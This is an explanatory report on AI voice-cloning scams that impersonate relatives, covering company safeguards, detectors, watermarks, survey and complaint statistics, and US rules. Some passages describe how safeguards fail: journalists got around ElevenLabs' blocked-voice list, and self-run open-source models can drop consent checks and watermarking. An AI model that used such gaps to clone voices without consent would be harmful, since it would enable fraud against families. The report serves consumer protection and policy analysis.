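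ElevenLabs' pages give conflicting accounts of the verification it requires in 2026. *Safety* mentions technical verification only for Professional cloning, which needs about 30 minutes of good audio, while *Voice cloning* describes a voice check for Instant cloning as well. Instant cloning matters more for family emergency scams because it works from less than two minutes of audio and cost $6 a month in November 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft (2026). ElevenLabs concedes that its check can confirm that the customer took part but can't guarantee that the voice in the recording is theirs.

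According to the same page, an Instant clone made from calm narration may sound different in strongly emotional speech. Farid said much the same about the tools available at the time of DeStefano's call.

### Blocked voices and suspicious scripts

After the Biden robocall, ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that its journalists could still clone the voices of Biden and celebrities such as Taylor Swift. Even a fully enforced list would not have helped the families, because a company can't list voices it doesn't know about. ElevenLabs' rules also forbid cloning a child's voice, which would have covered 15-year-old Briana DeStefano, and Hassan asks in her letter how the company enforces that rule.

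A service that turns typed text into speech has another chance to stop a scam, because it receives the words before the victim hears them. ElevenLabs uses software and human reviewers to look for violations of its rules. A filter should flag the bail speech that Speechify's voices delivered, though it might also flag a scene from a crime novel. It would have found almost nothing to flag in the few words that the Perkins' "son" spoke. With voice conversion, the company would have to transcribe the speech before filtering it.

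### Detectors and watermarks

ElevenLabs released its promised detector in June 2023. It looked for traces that the company's software leaves in audio. At launch, ElevenLabs said the detector was more than 99% accurate on unaltered files. Phone calls routinely compress speech, though, and accuracy fell to just over 90% after the kinds of compression or echo that the company had tested. More processing lowered it further.

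ElevenLabs' later instructions, *AI speech classifier*, gave two more useful figures for unmodified audio. Recall was 80%, so the detector missed one in five of the company's own clips. Precision was 99%, meaning that almost every clip it flagged came from ElevenLabs. But precision depends on how common such clips are. If the company tested equal numbers of its own clips and others, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. Among 10,000 calls, 100 made with ElevenLabs, the detector would then catch 80 and raise about 80 false alarms.

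The detector also needs updating as new voice models are released. By August 2025, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page warned that the tool could not reliably recognise speech from the company's own v3 model.

A watermark avoids some of these problems because the company hides a signal in the audio when generating it. ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in June 2026. Its current detector looks for the watermark first and uses the older method if it finds none. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that audio made before June 2026 has no watermark, so the watermark could not show whether ElevenLabs' software was used in the 2023 cases, even if recordings turned up.

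None of this helps much during a call. Ruth Card would have had to record her "grandson", sign in to a website and upload the file while he pleaded for bail. A negative result would not have shown that the caller was her grandson, since another company's software or a human actor could have produced the voice. Michigan Public (2024) reported that detectors covering many companies' products have trouble with noisy or degraded audio. The same year, the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian told PolitiFact, "I cannot recommend one for use."

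Detectors are better suited to investigations, where someone has a recording and time to run several tests. To protect a person during a call, the phone or network would have to check the audio automatically. ElevenLabs' *Will watermarks cause my content to be flagged, downranked, or demonetized* states that no other platform can yet read the company's watermarks.

### Withheld products and downloadable models

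Some companies kept their cloning systems from the public. Microsoft did not share the code for VALL-E and also withheld VALL-E 2, citing the risk of someone "impersonating a specific speaker". OpenAI restricted access to Voice Engine. Both restrictions were still in place when Claburn wrote in March 2025, but by then anyone could clone a voice elsewhere for free or for a few dollars.

Today a fraudster can clone a voice without using a company's website. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* reports making 5,120 fake recordings with eight open-source cloning models, including Chatterbox, Qwen3-TTS and XTTS2. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account and leaves no customer record. They can ignore any consent check or list of blocked voices, and can remove any watermarking step from the code.

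Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. The argument is that downloading and running a model takes more skill than filling in a web form, and some would-be fraudsters won't bother, though the extra effort required is shrinking. Hassan's letter quotes NCC Group security researchers, who found in 2025 that even people with "limited technical and financial means" could clone voices in real time.

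Company safeguards are least likely to deter an organised ring. A call centre that takes millions of dollars from grandparents can pay someone to install voice-cloning software once for every caller to use. Safeguards should work better against people acting alone, or in a hurry, who choose the most convenient service. The Biden audio is only one case, but it supports Gedye's position because ElevenLabs could ban the account used to make it. Better checks would make some frauds harder and others easier to trace, but would do little to stop the most capable criminals.

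### The senators' letters

Congress first questioned the government about voice cloning. In 2023 Senators Klobuchar and Collins asked federal agencies what they were doing about fraud that used the technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, about scams in general.

On 16 April 2026, Hassan wrote to four companies that sell synthetic voices: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how it confirms a speaker's consent, whether it flags phrases common in scams, and when it reports customers to the police. Hassan also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent the company had detected, and how many of those it found only after the clone existed. Those numbers would show how well the safeguards work in practice, which outside tests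 can't.

According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. ElevenLabs told Axios it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocked celebrity voices and automated and human review. The other three did not immediately respond. The ElevenLabs statement, as Axios reported it, included none of the numbers Hassan had requested.

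## What US authorities warned of, counted and changed

US authorities first offered advice. On 20 March 2023, the FTC published an alert about a grandson who says he has wrecked a car and landed in jail. The agency explained that a scammer could clone a relative's voice from a short clip posted online, and told readers, "Don't trust the voice." It advised them to call the relative on a number they knew was right and, if nobody answered, to try other family members or friends. The alert described what scammers could do but gave no count of actual cases.

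### Why calling back works

Calling the relative's own number works however good the voice clone is, because the target doesn't have to judge a voice. The call goes to the relative's phone even if the scammer spoofed that number on caller ID. The check can fail if the scammer has stolen the phone or taken over the number.

The hard part of checking the story is getting a chance to call the relative. Scammers explain in advance why the relative can't be reached. The caller posing as Schildhorn's son, for example, said the police had his phone. DeStefano was still on the line with her caller, so another mother checked for her.

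A family code word lets the target test the caller during the call, even when nobody can reach the real relative. The family agrees on a word or phrase in advance, and a scammer can't learn it from a voice sample if nobody has said it in a recording. But the target has to remember to ask, and a caller can blame shock or a head injury for forgetting the answer. A wrong answer is a good reason to hang up and check, though it doesn't prove that the relative is safe.

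The FTC's 2023 alert did not mention code words, but readers suggested them in the comments. One grandmother wrote that callers hung up when she asked for the sentence she had agreed on with her grandsons. Other readers preferred to ask for a parent's name, but someone pointed out that a scammer could find that on social media. A trick question is harder to prepare for. One man asked a caller posing as his grandchild when they had last spoken to their grandmother, and the caller said two weeks ago, although she had died a few years earlier.

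The FBI recommended a secret family word in a public warning in December 2024. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) gave the same advice to the Senate Special Committee on Aging on 29 July 2026. Ferraro, a lawyer who had advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on cybersecurity, also told people to listen to a caller's tone and word choice for hints of AI. The second suggestion is much weaker, since listeners in the Berkeley experiment often missed clones even when they knew to expect some.

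The FTC issued another alert in November 2026, this time on "grandkid scams". The agency now warned of fake video as well as cloned voices, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), an AI-assisted article on a site that earns commission from security products. The FTC also said that scammers use social media to learn where family members live. Its main advice was still to contact the relative separately. The article also recommends a safe word, but that is the site's own tip.

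### What older people said they would do

For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues asked people in the age group that grandparent scams target how they would protect themselves. The 37 participants, aged 70 to 94, lived in an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. In six focus groups of about an hour each, held in February and March 2025, they discussed AI, online safety and scams that use a deepfake (AI-made audio or video) to impersonate a relative.

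After the group discussed how these scams work, most participants said they knew about them. Some doubted that a fake voice could fool them, while others, especially those who had lost money to scams before, feared making a mistake.

They described three kinds of protection, all of which relied on younger relatives. Many let unknown callers leave a message, often because a grandchild had told them to, but some had missed urgent medical notifications that way. Many would call a family member to check, though some realized this wouldn't help if nobody answered. Many had already agreed on code words. One woman had used a simpler test. When a recent caller asked whether she didn't know his name, she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. In the Regina calls, by contrast, the grandparents offered a name themselves.

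LaRubbio and colleagues noted that people use code words and family questions only once they are suspicious, which is the main weakness of these checks. A better clone makes suspicion less likely. A family could avoid this problem by asking for the word whenever anyone requests money by phone, however genuine the call seems. The researchers, two of whom were at high schools, proposed that schools teach students to set up a code word with their grandparents.

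The study covered one facility and recorded what people said they would do, so it can't show how they would act if they heard a sobbing voice on the phone. Card and her husband hurried to the bank without calling their grandson first.

### What the counts leave out

Verma quoted FTC figures for 2022, when the agency received over 36,000 reports of people posing as friends or family. Over 5,100 of these scams took place by phone, with losses of over $11 million, an average of roughly $2,150 per phone report ($11,000,000 ÷ 5,100). The Perkins lost about seven times that average. The average includes any people who reported a call but paid nothing, so the typical payment may have been larger.

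These figures do not show whether any of the voices were cloned. Despite its headline, Ars Technica's *Thousands scammed by AI voices mimicking loved ones in emergencies* (2023) contained only one figure in the thousands, the FTC's count of phone victims. Nobody had counted how many of those victims heard a clone, and it could have been anywhere from none to most of them.

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures for online crime reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Distress scams, the FBI's name for family emergency scams, accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the total.

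Even that small share may be too high, because Money, a personal finance site, gives the same $5 million as the loss from all grandparent scams, with or without AI. But if the figure does cover all grandparent scams, it is far too low. The Montreal callers indicted in Vermont allegedly took more than $21 million over about three years, or about $7 million a year, which is more than the FBI's national figure for 2025. Victims who hand cash to a courier after a phone call may not think to report it to IC3, which collects reports of internet crime.

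Underreporting makes all these numbers too low. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that victims or their families reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. Among people who didn't report a scam to anyone, 75% thought reporting wouldn't help them get the money back and 58% didn't know where to go.

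Victims' guesses about AI can push the count either way. The FBI applied its AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, so the count missed victims who never suspected a clone and included those who heard a human actor and wrongly blamed AI. As an invented example, if 10% of reported calls used a clone, and half of those victims and one in ten of the others mentioned AI, the FBI would label 5% of the calls correctly and 9% wrongly. The total of 14% would be close to the true 10%, although nearly two-thirds of the labels would be wrong. Correcting for underreporting therefore can't show how many calls used cloned voices. More publicity about cloning could also raise the count even if scammers changed nothing.

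Asking people directly about AI produces a higher figure. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in early 2026 about scams in their households during 2025, and 12% of the scams included AI or a deepfake, according to respondents. The share was 2.2% in the FBI's complaint data, where people had to raise the subject themselves. Both figures cover every kind of scam, including fake investment videos and online shops, and depend on what victims believed. Gallup warned that victims may find AI hard to detect.

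The survey also counted only scams in which somebody lost money or gave away access to an account. That would include the Perkins' case but not those of Card, DeStefano and Schildhorn. Official reports can include failed attempts, but only if the target reports them, and Card did not.

### Are older people the main targets?

*Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, Malek Ash's summary of Gallup's survey findings, reports no difference between age groups in the share of US adults scammed during 2025. This is the best survey evidence on the question, and it contradicts the news stories and officials that often describe older people as the main victims. Ferraro told the senators that older people are five times more likely than younger people to lose money in a scam, and attributed the figure to the head of a charity affiliated with AARP. Gallup drew its sample to represent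 all US adults and didn't rely on people coming forward, so its result deserves more weight than Ferraro's second-hand figure.

Older victims lose larger sums. People aged 60 and over filed about 20% of IC3's complaints in 2025 but reported 37% of the losses. The gap was wider among complaints that mentioned AI, of which they filed 14% but reported 39% of the losses. Their losses in these cases averaged about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Since most of the money went to investment fraud, the difference probably has more to do with retirement savings than with scams that clone a grandchild's voice.

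The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) adjusted for the size of each age group and found a similar pattern in reports about people posing as businesses or government agencies. It did not cover scammers posing as relatives. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report losing $10,000 or more, and three times as likely to report losing over $100,000. Older adults' reports of losses of at least $10,000 rose from 1,790 in 2020 to 8,269 in 2024.

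None of these sources measures who receives family emergency calls. A caller who says "grandma" is looking for an older person, and the Canadian police notices described older victims. But the same trick works on parents of any age, as DeStefano's call showed. The evidence supports warning grandparents specifically and expecting larger losses among older people, but it doesn't support telling a 45-year-old parent that they aren't at risk.

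### The robocall ruling and the detection contest

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden message in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones, count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That 1991 law already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The ruling made it easier to act against anyone who sends cloned messages to thousands of phones.

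The ruling fits a family emergency scam less well, because it applies only if a machine produced the voice. It does not cover an actor sobbing into the phone. The law already covered a prerecorded scream before 2024, and a live caller using voice conversion is a harder case because a person is talking. The ruling could have covered the call to DeStefano if the girl's voice was a clone, but nobody has established that it was. Card and the Perkins were in Canada, so American law would have applied only if their callers had phoned from the United States.

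The call DeStefano received was also illegal without the ruling. Federal law already made it a crime to send a threat to kidnap or injure someone across state or national borders in order to extort money, whether or not anybody paid. Ferraro told the senators that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI." The police told DeStefano that the call was a prank. They had a problem of evidence and priorities, which a new definition of "artificial" would not have solved.

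The FTC tried to encourage technical defences with its Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest announced in November 2023 with a top prize of $25,000. It named the winners in April 2024. One winner, AI Detect, used software to tell real speech from synthetic speech. Another, OriginStory, put sensors in a microphone to confirm that a human was speaking at the moment of recording. DeFake added small distortions to recordings before people posted them, to make the voices harder to clone.

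All of this came too late for the three families. DeFake might have protected the Perkins' son if he had treated his snowmobiling videos with it and the callers had used them, but both conditions are guesses. The other two approaches would have to be built into phones or networks to help during a call, and the prize doesn't oblige any phone company to do that.

### The impersonation rule

The FTC's most direct legal step was a rule against impersonating a government body or a business, which took effect in April 2024. The rule lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. By mid-2026 the FTC had brought a dozen actions under it and obtained over $70 million for consumers. The defendants it named from 2025 onward included sellers of health insurance, debt relief and money-making schemes. Unlike callers using unknown numbers, these were businesses that investigators could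 identify.

The rule covers impersonation of government bodies and businesses, so it doesn't apply to the central lie in a family emergency scam, that the caller is a relative. It may cover an accomplice who pretends to be a police officer or a court official, as in the fake courthouse call in Schildhorn's case, because that is impersonating the government. The Perkins' "lawyer" is a less certain case, since it might depend on whether he claimed to represent a real firm. The rule would not have applied to the calls to Card, who heard only a "grandson", or DeStefano, whose caller presented himself as a kidnapper.

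In February 2024 the FTC proposed two additions that would have mattered more. The first would have banned impersonating individuals, which would have covered the relative's voice in all three calls, whether software or an actor produced it. The second would have made suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for illegal impersonation. This could have applied to voice-cloning companies.

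The FTC does not appear to have adopted either addition. Ferraro still described the protection of individuals as a proposal in July 2026, and that summer the FTC mentioned only government and business impersonators in its account of the rule. Its public campaign in June, Never Ever, had the same focus.

Supplier liability would have given companies a stronger reason to check consent before selling a voice clone. It would not have led investigators to DeStefano's caller unless they could first work out which company's product, if any, had made the voice. It would also have done little to stop a scammer who had already downloaded a model. In the cases of Card and the Perkins, American rules might have applied to an American supplier but not to a caller outside the United States.

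### The law in 2026

When Ferraro testified, Congress had not passed a law aimed at deepfake fraud. Some states had their own laws, and federal regulators were relying on general ones. He asked for more education through places such as senior centres and pharmacies, closer coordination between agencies, and wider use of tools that detect AI content or record where media came from. Education is the most relevant of these to phone calls, since a label on a video file doesn't help someone identify a caller.

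The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, introduced in 2025, would set up a task force to study AI and fraud in the financial sector. That could lead to better practice at banks; an alert bank manager stopped the scam that targeted Card. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced the same year, would increase the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. To use those penalties in a case like the Perkinses', prosecutors would have to find the caller and then prove that the son's voice was artificial.
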